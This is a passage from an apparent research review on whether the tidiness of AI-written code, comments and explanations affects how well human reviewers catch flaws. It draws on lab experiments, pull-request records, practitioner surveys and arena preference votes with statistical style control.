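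This is weak evidence about polish, because complexity is mostly in what a program does, and a function with nine branches still has nine after someone has indented it properly. Polish could lower the false-acceptance rate by making code easier to follow. But if complexity pushes people towards rules of thumb, "neat code is good code" may be one of them, and polish could then do the most damage in complicated code, where clear layout would also be most useful. Only an experiment that varied both complexity and polish could show which influence is stronger.

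The label's lack of effect is easier to interpret. It suggests that telling reviewers an AI wrote a revision does not by itself make them much more or less careful, at least for a small suggestion in 2026. Earlier experiments found more of an effect. For *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (2020), Huang, Leach and colleagues put 37 computing students in a brain scanner and showed them 60 real pull requests from C and C++ projects. Each came with a profile that presented its author as a man, a woman or a machine. Different students saw the same change attributed to different authors, so code quality could not explain a difference in acceptance.

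The students accepted fewer of the changes attributed to a machine and more of those attributed to women, and they spent less time reviewing the changes attributed to women. When asked, they acknowledged a bias against machines but not a gender bias. So reviewers cannot always say what is influencing them, and asking them whether neat formatting sways them may not reveal much.

Huang's experiment has limited relevance to AI-written code now because the "machine" was an automated repair tool that predates the current kind of AI model, and each pull request was on screen for 25 seconds, which forces people to rely on easily noticed cues. The researchers also compared acceptance across labels, not between sound and faulty changes, so the students' caution towards machines could have meant that they accepted fewer bugs, rejected more good changes, or both.

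A smaller laboratory study by Tang and colleagues looked at how people treat code they know came from an AI model. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 students in the study inspected and repaired generated code, and some knew its origin. Those who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects. That fits the suggestion by Agarwal and colleagues that scepticism can compensate for plausible-looking code. But the students had to repair the code, which requires far more engagement than clicking "accept".

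Changing the label on code doesn't change how polished the code is, so it is a poor way to test the effect of polish. Hiding that an AI wrote the code would help if reviewers missed its flaws mainly because they trusted machines, but if they missed them because the code looked competent, hiding its origin would not help and might remove a useful warning.

### Explanations and confident prose

AI systems now describe their own code changes and review other people's. Experiments on these descriptions and reviews are relevant to comments and docstrings, which also give reviewers a written interpretation of the code.

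Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, gave 34 participants nine real pull requests from a Python project, with an AI model's recommendation to accept or reject each one. The recommendation came alone, with the model's review comments, or with both the comments and short explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

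Participants trusted the system most when it gave the fullest explanations, rating it 3.99 out of 5. But they followed its recommendation most often, in 89% of cases, when they saw the review comments without the extra explanations. Both trust and agreement were lowest when they saw only the recommendation. The researchers suggest that detailed explanations may prompt people to question the AI more. A rise in reported trust therefore need not mean an equally large rise in acceptance, which is a reason for caution about the trust ratings in the Air Force experiments. The reasons participants gave most often for their decisions were changes in readability and the correctness of the implementation.

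Agreeing with the AI, like accepting code, is good only when the AI is right, so the 89% agreement does not show how well participants judged the changes.

Text that accompanies code can also direct reviewers' attention. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues put 48 quality problems into small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers do 72 reviews. Some developers started with a review by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the places it mentioned, while developers working alone commented on a wider range of places. Those given the review found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

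In a third condition, the developers received a review that correctly identified every planted problem. They still took as long as those working alone, because they had to understand each point and check it against the code. This is encouraging, since it suggests that reviewers don't simply accept what they read. However, these comments were criticisms, which gave the developers something specific to check. Reviewers may move on without checking when a comment is reassuring.

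*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) also tested whether existing criticism distracts reviewers. The researchers had 85 developers review code, and some of them saw an earlier reviewer's remark pointing out a bug. The remark made no difference for three of the four bugs tested, although the researchers had expected it to make people look for more bugs of that type and overlook others. The exception was a missing check for an empty value, which reviewers rarely look for. People who saw a remark about one were more likely to find a second, and they were no worse at finding other bugs.

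The clearest evidence that fluent wording hides errors comes from prose answers by models that are now several years old. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Participants in their small user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They also preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, citing its thoroughness and articulate style. Kabir's team did not test the wrong answers in a clumsier style, so the study does not show how many of the errors participants would have missed anyway.

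Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did vary the style in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had models write more and less assertive answers and asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived, making answers seem more accurate than they were. Research on polish needs a similar experiment with code, which, unlike the prose in this study, reviewers can run and test.

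Missed flaws do the most harm in security code, but the evidence there is mostly about people writing code rather than reviewing it. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, which *Plausible Is Not Enough* also summarises, 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. This combination is worrying, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of polish, because the assistant changed nearly everything about the task, including who wrote the first draft and how much the participants had to think. Neat-looking suggestions may have contributed to their confidence, and so may the belief that the machine knew more about encryption than they did.

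### Looking for a flaw and being able to see it

Experiments that changed the appearance of flawed code mostly suggest that polish helps reviewers. They found fewer defects when indentation was bad, found defects faster when names were clear, and had the least success with the messiest versions. But participants in the studies by Fakhoury and by Albayrak and Davenport knew they were looking for defects, and Fakhoury's students knew that each method contained a bug. Someone who knows there is a bug cannot decide from a quick look that the code is fine, which is the decision polish is supposed to encourage.

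Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) found in *Less is More* that asking developers to focus on security during a review made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection, even when the researchers tailored it to the vulnerabilities in the code. Many of the developers who missed the flaw could presumably have spotted it but were not looking for it.

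To catch a flaw, a reviewer must read the code carefully and then recognise the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of reviewers read a plain function carefully and half of those recognise the flaw, so 40% of all reviewers catch it. Now suppose that polish makes the flaw easier to recognise, so that 60% of careful readers spot it, but that only 60% of reviewers still read carefully. Then 36% of all reviewers catch it, and the false-acceptance rate rises from 60% to 64%. In a bug hunt, where everyone reads carefully, detection would instead rise from 50% to 60%, and polish would look clearly beneficial. With these numbers, polish lowers overall detection if fewer than about 67% of reviewers read the polished code carefully.

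Hardly anyone has measured that share. The best evidence that comments do not reduce it is the extra time Kaufman's participants spent on commented assertions, but they too were asked about correctness. Participants in Li's experiment were freer to stop checking, and they copied more of the AI's code when it had comments, but the experiment included no flawed code. The practitioners' belief that polished code gets a shallower review is therefore still plausible, but it has not been tested in the conditions they describe.

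Indentation and accurate names probably help people who are already reading carefully, and none of these experiments found that they made anyone accept more bugs. Comments are riskier because an incomplete one may leave readers more confident and less accurate. None of the experiments tested the most dangerous kind of comment, an assurance that code elsewhere is safe, like the one in the database function.

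## What pull-request records and reviewers' own accounts show

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the code and often told participants to look for faults. On a real project, reviewers get whatever the agent wrote and decide for themselves how closely to check it. Researchers can study this kind of review through public records of what happens to each pull request and through surveys of how reviewers decide. Both sources are closer to everyday review than a laboratory is, but neither lets researchers change the polish of the code while keeping everything else the same. They do help answer the more basic question of whether AI-written code is tidier than human code.

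### Is AI-written code tidier?

The largest comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, covers 787,562 functions that people wrote for open-source projects in Python, Java and C. The researchers gave three AI models each function's description, name and inputs, and had each model write its own version. On average, the AI versions were about half as long as the human ones, at 6.6 lines versus 12.8 in Python and 11.4 versus 26.4 in C.

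The AI code was also more regular. To measure this, the researchers replaced names and values with placeholders, then trained a simple statistical model on each author's code to predict the next symbol from the few before it. Less regular code is harder to predict, and human code was the hardest to predict in all three languages. In Python, it had about 0.95 bits of surprise per symbol, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the AI models' code.

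The researchers did not measure most of what a reviewer would call tidiness, so the short, regular code may not have looked tidy to a reviewer. They deleted comments before measuring regularity, normalised the indentation, and excluded style and documentation rules from their defect count.

In *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code-review tool, classified the problems in 470 open-source pull requests, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. Formatting problems were 2.66 times as common in the AI group, naming inconsistencies nearly twice as common, and readability problems more than three times as common. Logic and correctness problems were 1.75 times as common. By these figures, AI code compares worse with human code on appearance than on logic, the reverse of what people who worry about polish usually assume.

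One reason to be careful with the figures is that the company recommends its own product at the end of the report. It also could not confirm who wrote the code, so some of the "human" pull requests may contain AI work. It counted problems per pull request, and a group of larger changes would have more problems of every kind, but size alone would not explain why readability problems rose more than logic errors.

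The two sets of results can both be right. CodeRabbit remarks that AI code often looks consistent but breaks local patterns of naming and structure. A neat function can still look out of place if the project abbreviates names or handles errors differently. A longtime maintainer would notice the mismatch at once, while a stranger comparing two snippets would see only neat code. Reviewers on real projects do complain about such things. Rahman and colleagues cite Haider and Zimmermann's analysis of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests, in which reviewers frequently raised documentation, refactoring and code style.

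AI code may not look better than human code to the people who review it, though it may to outsiders. How it looks may also depend on the model.

### Does regular code have fewer faults?

The comparison of functions is also a rough test of whether clean-looking code is more likely to be sound. The researchers counted warnings from static analysers, which inspect code without running it, and checked whether more regular code had fewer warnings after adjusting for length.

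In human code, less predictable functions had slightly more warnings, with correlations of 0.05 or 0.06 in each language. In Python, the relationship was reversed for two of the AI models, DeepSeek-Coder (−0.18) and Qwen (−0.14). Their most predictable functions had more warnings, because much of what made them predictable was boilerplate that repeated the same faults, such as accepting an input and never using it. Code by OpenAI's models followed the human pattern.

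These correlations are weak, and regularity is related to polish but not identical to it. Still, they fit the argument that a tidy appearance is better evidence about human code than about machine code, and they suggest that the size of this difference depends on the model.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* also concludes that AI functions are short partly because they leave things out, such as error handling, edge cases and input checks. If so, reviewers may find the omissions hard to spot, because code can look tidy without a necessary check. However, the researchers mostly inferred the omissions from code length. They did not test whether any function worked, and the models received only a description of each function, so they had no information about checks that the rest of the project required. More direct evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-Coder's C code ignored error codes returned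 by other functions far more often than human code did, but the other models' code did not show this pattern. CodeRabbit found gaps in error handling nearly twice as often in AI pull requests as in human ones.

The three models are also old now. The Python and Java code labelled as OpenAI's came from GPT-3.5. As a check, the researchers gave 600 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. It wrote functions without the boilerplate, almost as long as the human ones in Python and Java and about four fifths as long in C. Its code triggered 933 defect warnings in total, against 947 for the human code, but it triggered security warnings on 28% of the Python tasks, against 15.5% for the human code.

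The newer model's code no longer had the brevity and repetition that distinguished older models' code, but in Python it still triggered security warnings on nearly twice as many tasks as human code did. This suggests that how AI code looks is not a reliable guide to its risk. However, the researchers chose these tasks because earlier models did badly on them, and a security warning does not prove that code has an exploitable vulnerability.

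### Who reviews an agent's pull request?

Polish can only sway a reviewer who looks at the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular projects on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public collection that many of these studies share. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by people, and 31% by both. People left a visible trace on only 16% of all the agents' pull requests.

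Much of this apparent lack of oversight reflects which projects agents work in. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of all agent pull requests and 30.8% of all human ones, with unreviewed pull requests included in the totals. A maintainer can also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, so a missing comment does not prove that nobody read the change.

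The content of the comments did differ. In those shared projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. The remaining comments include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), which the researchers counted as human review after trying and failing to separate them consistently from substantive feedback.

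Rahman and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. The extra rounds do not necessarily mean that reviewers took more care. Reviewers may have been more suspicious of the code, but it may also have needed more repairs, and asking an agent for another revision is easier than asking a busy colleague. If polish made reviewers careless, one might expect fewer rounds, so the finding is weak evidence against that idea. However, the analysis covers only review conversations, so it would miss the most careless approvals, which are given without any discussion.

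Agarwal and colleagues analysed a different collection of public pull requests and found less discussion, not more. Maintainers merged agents' changes several times faster than human ones. The developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, whereas 21.5% of human pull requests had no reviewer besides their author. Whether agents' code gets less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work, and both choices are defensible.

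The trend over time is just as unclear. In the same data, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual figure for human pull requests. Reviewers could have become more sceptical after their initial enthusiasm. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more of the agents' code and commented less over time. Those reviewers might have become less careful because the code always looked fine, or they might have learned, correctly, that the agents were improving.

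### More duplication and milder comments

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) is a study of pull requests that is often cited as direct evidence that polish hides flaws. It measured how often agents write code that duplicates what the project already has. Duplicated code can work correctly, but it is harder to maintain because someone may fix a bug in one copy without knowing about the other.

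To find duplicates that look different but do the same thing, the researchers used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists. They compared every new function f in a pull request with every function g already in the project and kept the closest match:

redundancy = the highest value of cos(v(f), v(g)) over all pairs f and g

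Here v(f) is the embedding of f, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers left out functions that had only been moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people.

The comparison required so much computation that it covers only 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI. The averages are surprisingly low for a measure that keeps only the closest match in a whole project. Many pull requests may have scored at or near zero, perhaps because they added no functions. If that was more common among human pull requests, part of the gap reflects what people were working on rather than how they wrote it.

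Huang and colleagues then ran an emotion classifier over the comments people left on 3,858 pull requests in Python projects. Most comments were neutral, whether an agent or a human had written the pull request. Comments on agents' pull requests scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness, while those on human pull requests scored higher for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers conclude that agents' code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant, so they miss the duplication.

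They did not test that explanation. They did not measure how plausible or polished the code looked, or check whether reviewers of the most redundant changes were the least critical. The duplication figure also comes from one project, while the emotion data come from many. And a reviewer can reject a change calmly. The comment "please use the existing helper" is neutral in tone but identifies exactly this kind of redundancy.

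The mild tone also has a simpler explanation. Duma and colleagues found that a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests in their sample were commands to a tool, and an emotion classifier will rate many such comments as neutral. People may also have little reason to be angry with software, or may not expect it to care. Some reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed described their comments on AI code as transactional and said they had stopped writing long explanations meant to teach the author.

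### Why merge records cannot isolate polish

Pull-request descriptions, in which authors explain their changes, are the closest these records come to a measure of presentation. Rahman and colleagues report that Watanabe and colleagues found systematic differences in how coding agents write these descriptions. Features of the descriptions were associated with how much reviewers engaged and whether maintainers merged the change.

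This result does not prove that good presentation gets code merged, because agents differ in skill as well as in how they write descriptions, and one that explains itself well may also write better code. A clear description can also help a reviewer check the change, much as good layout can. Duma and colleagues cite a study by Gong and colleagues in which maintainers were slower and less likely to merge agents' pull requests when the descriptions did not match the code, which suggests that reviewers compare the two.

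The work itself also differs, because developers choose which jobs to give an agent, and some kinds of change are much easier to get merged than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maintainers merge 90% of documentation changes and 50% of new features, and pay no attention to polish. If 80% of the polished pull requests are documentation and 20% are features, maintainers merge 82% of them. If the plain ones have the opposite mix, maintainers merge 58%. The mix of work produces the whole gap of 24 percentage points, which could be mistaken for an effect of polish.

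Researchers can adjust for the type of task and the size of the change, but a project's records leave out many of the reasons for a decision. Maintainers close good changes because somebody else fixed the problem first or the project is going in another direction, and they merge mediocre ones because a release is due. According to Agarwal and colleagues, studies that share much of the same data have produced conflicting results even on whether agents' changes are larger than human ones and whether maintainers accept more or fewer of them. Results vary with the agents and projects that researchers include.

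The biggest limitation of merge records is that they don't show whether the code was correct. Calculating a false-acceptance rate requires a count of flawed changes, which nobody has for a real project. Automated tests only partly fill this gap, since code can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody thought to test.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers directly to judge AI-written patches that had passed automated tests. The maintainers often rejected the patches for their style or quality, so appearance and maintainability counted against code that seemed to work.

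This fits CodeRabbit's picture of AI code that clashes with its surroundings, and it suggests that maintainers don't accept whatever an agent produces. It doesn't show that polish has no effect on them. Every patch in that comparison had passed its tests, so we can't tell from the rejections how many broken patches the same maintainers would have accepted. A maintainer who cares enough about appearance to reject working code may also accept broken code that looks neat.

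### What reviewers say about plausible code

Reviewers often say that AI code looks right when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues based their theory on blogs and Reddit threads that contain many such remarks, including one writer's warning that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". In their theory, polish makes reviews shallower, while scepticism makes them deeper but slower.

Polish lowers scepticism, because people take a clean block of code as a sign of safety. Scepticism rises again when they see an AI produce different output from one run to the next. If this is right, polish should mislead people most when they are new to a tool and have not yet seen it fail.

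An AI model did the first round of qualitative coding on the 3,100 documents behind the theory, working from three perspectives. One was meant to look for ways AI might erode review, and another for ways AI might strengthen it. The researchers then built the theory by hand. They warn that their sources over-represent enthusiastic early adopters and include vendor marketing, and that AI may have written some of them.

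In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they start with less trust in the correctness of AI code than of human code, 24% reported the same trust and 11% reported more. If part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time, 19% said they would block a human-written change until the doubt was settled, and 44% said they would block an AI-written one.

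Respondents also wanted different evidence before approving human and AI code. For human code, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41%). For AI code, it was having reasoned through the critical cases themselves (55%), and only 24% chose tests. Several said that AI-written tests can be as superficial as the code they accompany. A long list of passing tests is also a kind of polish, since it looks reassuring whatever the tests check.

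The survey result most relevant to polish is that 46 of the 158 people who described AI pull requests as harder to approve mentioned code that looks clean or convincing but hides errors. That is 29.1% of this group and about a fifth of all 225 who answered. The question asked what makes AI pull requests harder to approve, which invites people to think of a difficulty. More people, 64, mentioned that AI code misses the project's context.

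*Who Pays the Review Cost?* evidently reports on the same 239 people, so it does not independently confirm these attitudes. In that paper, Rahman and colleagues asked how likely respondents were to accept various changes without asking for more explanation, assuming all automated checks had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
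|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code whose parts run at the same time | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap was largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code to make it more polished without changing what it does. Respondents were especially unwilling to trust that an AI's refactoring had left the code's behaviour unchanged. They were already wary of security-sensitive code whoever wrote it, so that figure could not fall much further when the code came from an AI.

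The real effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps. The question about AI code always came second, and it asked about further *human* explanation, which may have prompted people to want some. The sample may also lean towards critics, because people fed up with AI pull requests had more reason to reply. The researchers emailed nearly 3,900 addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, so at most about 6% of those emailed took part.

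Fluent text with little content may now even count against a change, at least among people who read a lot of it. When the researchers asked what makes people postpone or skip an AI pull request, the most common answer, chosen by 65%, was a vague or generic AI-written description. Clear descriptions still matter, and 57% said they require one before they start.

### What reviewers cannot report

Surveys have trouble measuring the effect of polish even when everyone answers honestly. Respondents who say that AI code looks right but is wrong are describing errors that were found. They can't report the errors that polish hid from them. A reviewer who has been fooled many times and one who has never been fooled could both say that they check AI code very carefully.

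People are also unreliable at reporting what influences them, as the brain-scanning experiment showed. It is easier to admit disliking AI code, which may even sound professional, than to admit approving something because it was neatly laid out. The published survey results do not list neat code among the influences on trust.

Some of the answers do not fit together well either. Respondents relied more on their own reasoning when approving AI code, yet fewer said they mentally simulate how it runs (46%, against 56% for human code). They reported using about three kinds of check on average for both, though more said they run or inspect the tests for AI code. Most also said they trust AI code less, but the largest experiment that changed only the label on a revision found no supported effect on what people accepted. Respondents may have been thinking of the whole situation, including who will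 answer questions about the code and maintain it, rather than just the label.

Even if reviewers were as wary of AI code as they say, their wariness would not remove all of the bias from polish, because it applies to AI code in general, while polish varies from one piece of code to the next. In the earlier example of a company comparing approval rates for two releases of its model, reviewers may distrust both releases equally and approve fewer changes from each than they would from a colleague. If they are still more lenient with neater code, the release that writes it will get the higher approval rate, whether or not its code has fewer bugs.

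## Preference votes and the statistical adjustment for style

A company that wants to compare two releases of its model can also show people an answer from each and ask which they prefer. Public websites called arenas do this on a large scale. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Some arenas use statistics to subtract the effect of an answer's appearance, which would meet the company's need if the method worked for code.

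### How votes become ratings

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arenas therefore usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning the vote, and a model that leads by 0.58 has a 64% chance. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and arenas usually rescale them so that a lead of 0.58 appears as 100 rating points.

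"Strength" here means only the ability to win votes. It can reflect the correctness of the answers or their tidiness, depending on which one visitors vote for, and nothing in the formula separates the two.

In 2024 Arena.ai, a site formerly known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, published an adjustment called *style control*, which adds terms for how the two answers differ in appearance:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

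The four z's are differences in length, headers, list items and bold text. Each γ measures how strongly votes correlate with one of these features, and the software estimates the γ's together with the models' strengths. It can separate the two because each model's formatting varies from answer to answer. If a model wins more often when it uses more bullet points than its opponent, the software attributes the extra wins to the bullet points rather than to the model's strength.

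Suppose two models are equally strong, and one answer has enough extra list items to add 0.29 to the sum. That answer wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.29) of the votes, or about 57%. For the adjusted ranking, the site orders the models by β alone, as if their answers always had the same length and formatting.

### How large the effects are

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the figure of 0.29 in *RSI Arena*. They had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting point, then invited people at a research conference and online to compare the results. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days of training before a second round of voting. A model trained by NVIDIA served as a reference in both rounds.

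The variable z measures the relative difference in the number of list items between two answers. The researchers divide the difference between the two counts by their total, then divide the result by its standard deviation across all comparisons. Twelve list items against four gives 0.5 before scaling, and so does three against one. The coefficient of 0.29 therefore applies to a relative difference of one standard deviation, and corresponds to about 50 rating points.

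The table shows the estimates from both rounds beside those that Arena.ai published in 2024. The sums in the last row use the unrounded figures.

| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena.ai, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| List items | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Headers | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Bold text | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The individual coefficients are unstable. Bold text mattered in the first round but not in the second, while the coefficient for length more than doubled. With only 795 usable votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, the margins of error are wide, and the first-round estimate for length is compatible with no effect. The sum of the four coefficients is much more stable. If the models were equally strong, an answer one unit ahead on all four features would win about 66% of votes in the first round and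 67% in the second. The four features together are therefore associated with winning, but because long answers tend to have more lists and more bold text, the votes can't be used to reliably estimate each feature's separate effect.

The same difficulty appears in a far larger set of votes. In Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, the data are 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Considering formatting alone, the researchers found that a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text went with 20% higher odds of winning. Once they added length and measures of language, such as variety of vocabulary, the figure for the same votes fell to 11%, which means winning about 53% of the time against an equally strong model. List items no longer had a clear effect. (These figures are not directly comparable with the coefficients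 in the table, because the French team scaled the plain difference in counts rather than the proportional one.)

Appearance also seems to matter less to people who have seen more of a model's output. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 16% when the visitor asked only one question before voting, and by 3% when the visitor continued the conversation. Visitors chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if people relied on formatting mainly when they had little else to judge by.

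### Formatting around the code

These are mostly votes on chat answers. Of the questions in RSI Arena that an AI model could sort by type, only 8% were about coding. In the French data, Zilinskas and colleagues used keywords to pick out 9,749 votes on requests for code, about 7% of the total. Among these votes, bold text was associated with 28% higher odds of winning, and putting code in its own block with 13% higher odds, before any adjustment for length. Code blocks make a program easier to copy, so the 13% figure may not reflect a bias.

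More importantly, style control has no term for indentation, variable names or docstrings. The headers and bold text it does measure belong to the prose around a program. If one model wrote the bare database function from earlier and another wrote the tidy version, the adjustment would account only for the tidy version's greater length.

The formatting counts can include code by mistake. The French team's search pattern for bold text matches text between pairs of asterisks, so it also matches part of the Python expression `a**2 + b**2`. Their pattern for headers matches a line that starts with a hash sign and a space, which is also how an unindented Python comment starts. Unless the researchers removed the code before counting, some of the formatting they counted in coding answers was arithmetic and comments.

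### Voting before and after running the program

Some arenas collect votes on code alone. In *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), programmers installed a code editor extension that showed them two AI completions, one above the other. They pressed one key to accept the top completion and another to accept the bottom one, and each acceptance counted as a vote. The researchers collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people on ten models.

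The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, which may be enough time to judge one line but is too short to run anything. The votes therefore reflect how code looks to a programmer who is about to use it. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with three standard tests of coding ability (−0.15 to 0.10) and a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding.

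The tests and the votes covered different work, so comparing them does not show that programmers voted for appearance over correctness. The tests lean towards self-contained puzzles, but only 18% of the programmers' tasks resembled those. Chi and colleagues found that the type of task often changed which model won. Ten models are also too few for a firm result. According to the calculation in RSI Arena, a correlation among ten models must exceed about 0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and even the 0.62 correlation falls short of that.

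The site described in *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets voters see what the code does before they choose. It runs both programs and shows the results together, so voters can click through two websites or play two games, and they can also edit the code. Over five months the site collected about 14,000 conversations, of which 4,731 had at least two exchanges, a program that someone had run, and a vote.

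Running the programs presumably changed some people's minds, but the published comparison doesn't measure this because no group voted on the same code without running it. Zhuo and colleagues had 15 AI models predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with its output as well, usually as text or a screenshot. Thirteen of them predicted better with the output. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, with three possible answers. So the votes depended partly on something easier to see in a program's output than in its code.

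Votes did not always reflect correctness. Many of the requests were for websites, games and diagrams, whose output can also look polished. A voter may prefer the better-looking of two web pages without noticing that its contact form sends nothing. Seeing the output raised the seven proprietary models' accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points on diagrams and 9 on algorithmic problems, but only 5 on web design.

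Running a program does not reveal every flaw either. Both versions of the database function work for most names, so a voter would discover the security hole only by trying an attack. Running the code does help voters catch programs that fail on ordinary inputs, which is an improvement over reading for seven seconds.

### Following instructions

Besides correctness and appearance, voters may also care whether a model did what the user asked, as Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *SWE-IF*, first released as *Vibe Checker*. They wrote 30 instructions that a program can check, such as keeping lines under 79 characters, using a particular docstring format or limiting how many branches a function has. They added these to existing coding problems and tested 31 models.

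Next they gave each model a combined score:

score = α × (instructions followed) + (1 − α) × (problems solved)

One study scored models on a weighted mix of instruction following and correctness, varied the weight on instructions from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with the models' coding ratings on LMArena, which are based on more than 800,000 votes. For everyday programming tasks, the correlation was highest with 40% of the weight on instructions by one measure and 70% by another. Instruction following alone predicted the ratings better than correctness alone on these tasks, but correctness was the better predictor on contest-style algorithm problems.

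The finding that a mixture beats either score alone is less impressive than it sounds. Setting α to 0 or 1 reproduces the single scores, so the best mixture can never do worse than either, and almost any two useful measures will do slightly better together. The size of the improvement matters more, and Zhong and colleagues describe it as a clear margin. They also compared whole models, not individual votes. Most of the voters had probably never asked for 79-character lines, and a model that follows instructions well may be better in other ways that voters notice.

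Half of the 30 instructions concern coding style or documentation, so a high score partly shows that a model can produce polish on request. A user who asks for a docstring and gets one has good reason to be pleased. But the ratings still correlated with these scores, which largely measure the code's own style, even though the ratings already included style control. Voters may be rewarding neat code in ways the adjustment doesn't account for, although the correlation could equally come from some broader ability that good models share.

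The researchers also found that extra requirements can make code less correct. When they added five instructions to the everyday tasks in a single prompt, none of which asked the code to behave differently, the average share of problems solved fell by about 6% of its original value. When they introduced the instructions one at a time and had the model revise its code, it fell by about 9%. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since some models were unaffected and Claude 4 Opus did slightly better with all five instructions in one prompt.

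### Experts disagree about comments

Using a single coefficient for a feature also assumes that voters broadly want the same thing, but the programmers in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) often wanted different things. The researchers paid 73 programmers to compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs that differed in commenting, readability, division into modules or efficiency. Three people judged each pair on a six-point scale, from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other.

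The experts disagreed most about commenting. Two experts judging the same pair differed by an average of 1.93 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.49 for readability. If they had chosen points completely at random, the average difference would have been 1.94. The comparison is rough because the experts did not use all six points equally, but it suggests that one expert's opinion of a heavily commented program does little to predict another's.

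An arena would hide this disagreement. If half its voters liked extra comments and the other half disliked them equally, the coefficient for comments would be near zero even though comments swayed many individual votes. The operator might wrongly conclude that comments had no influence. A model could also gain or lose rating points when the mix of voters changed.

Participants also gave these preferences under unusual conditions. Each program had a label such as "minimal commenting" or "extensive commenting", so they knew how the two differed. They chose the program they would use in their daily work, assuming that both solved the problem. An AI model had written the more heavily commented versions, and the researchers checked them by running both programs in each pair and comparing the results.

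Agreement between two programs does not prove that either is right, however. The paper illustrates commenting with a function that generates Fibonacci numbers. The function rejects negative inputs but crashes when given zero. The heavily commented version also crashes on zero, even though it includes a comment that it handles incorrect input. Mokhova and colleagues were not testing whether anyone would notice the bug, so the ratings can't show whether that comment made it easier to miss.

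### Merit that the adjustment removes

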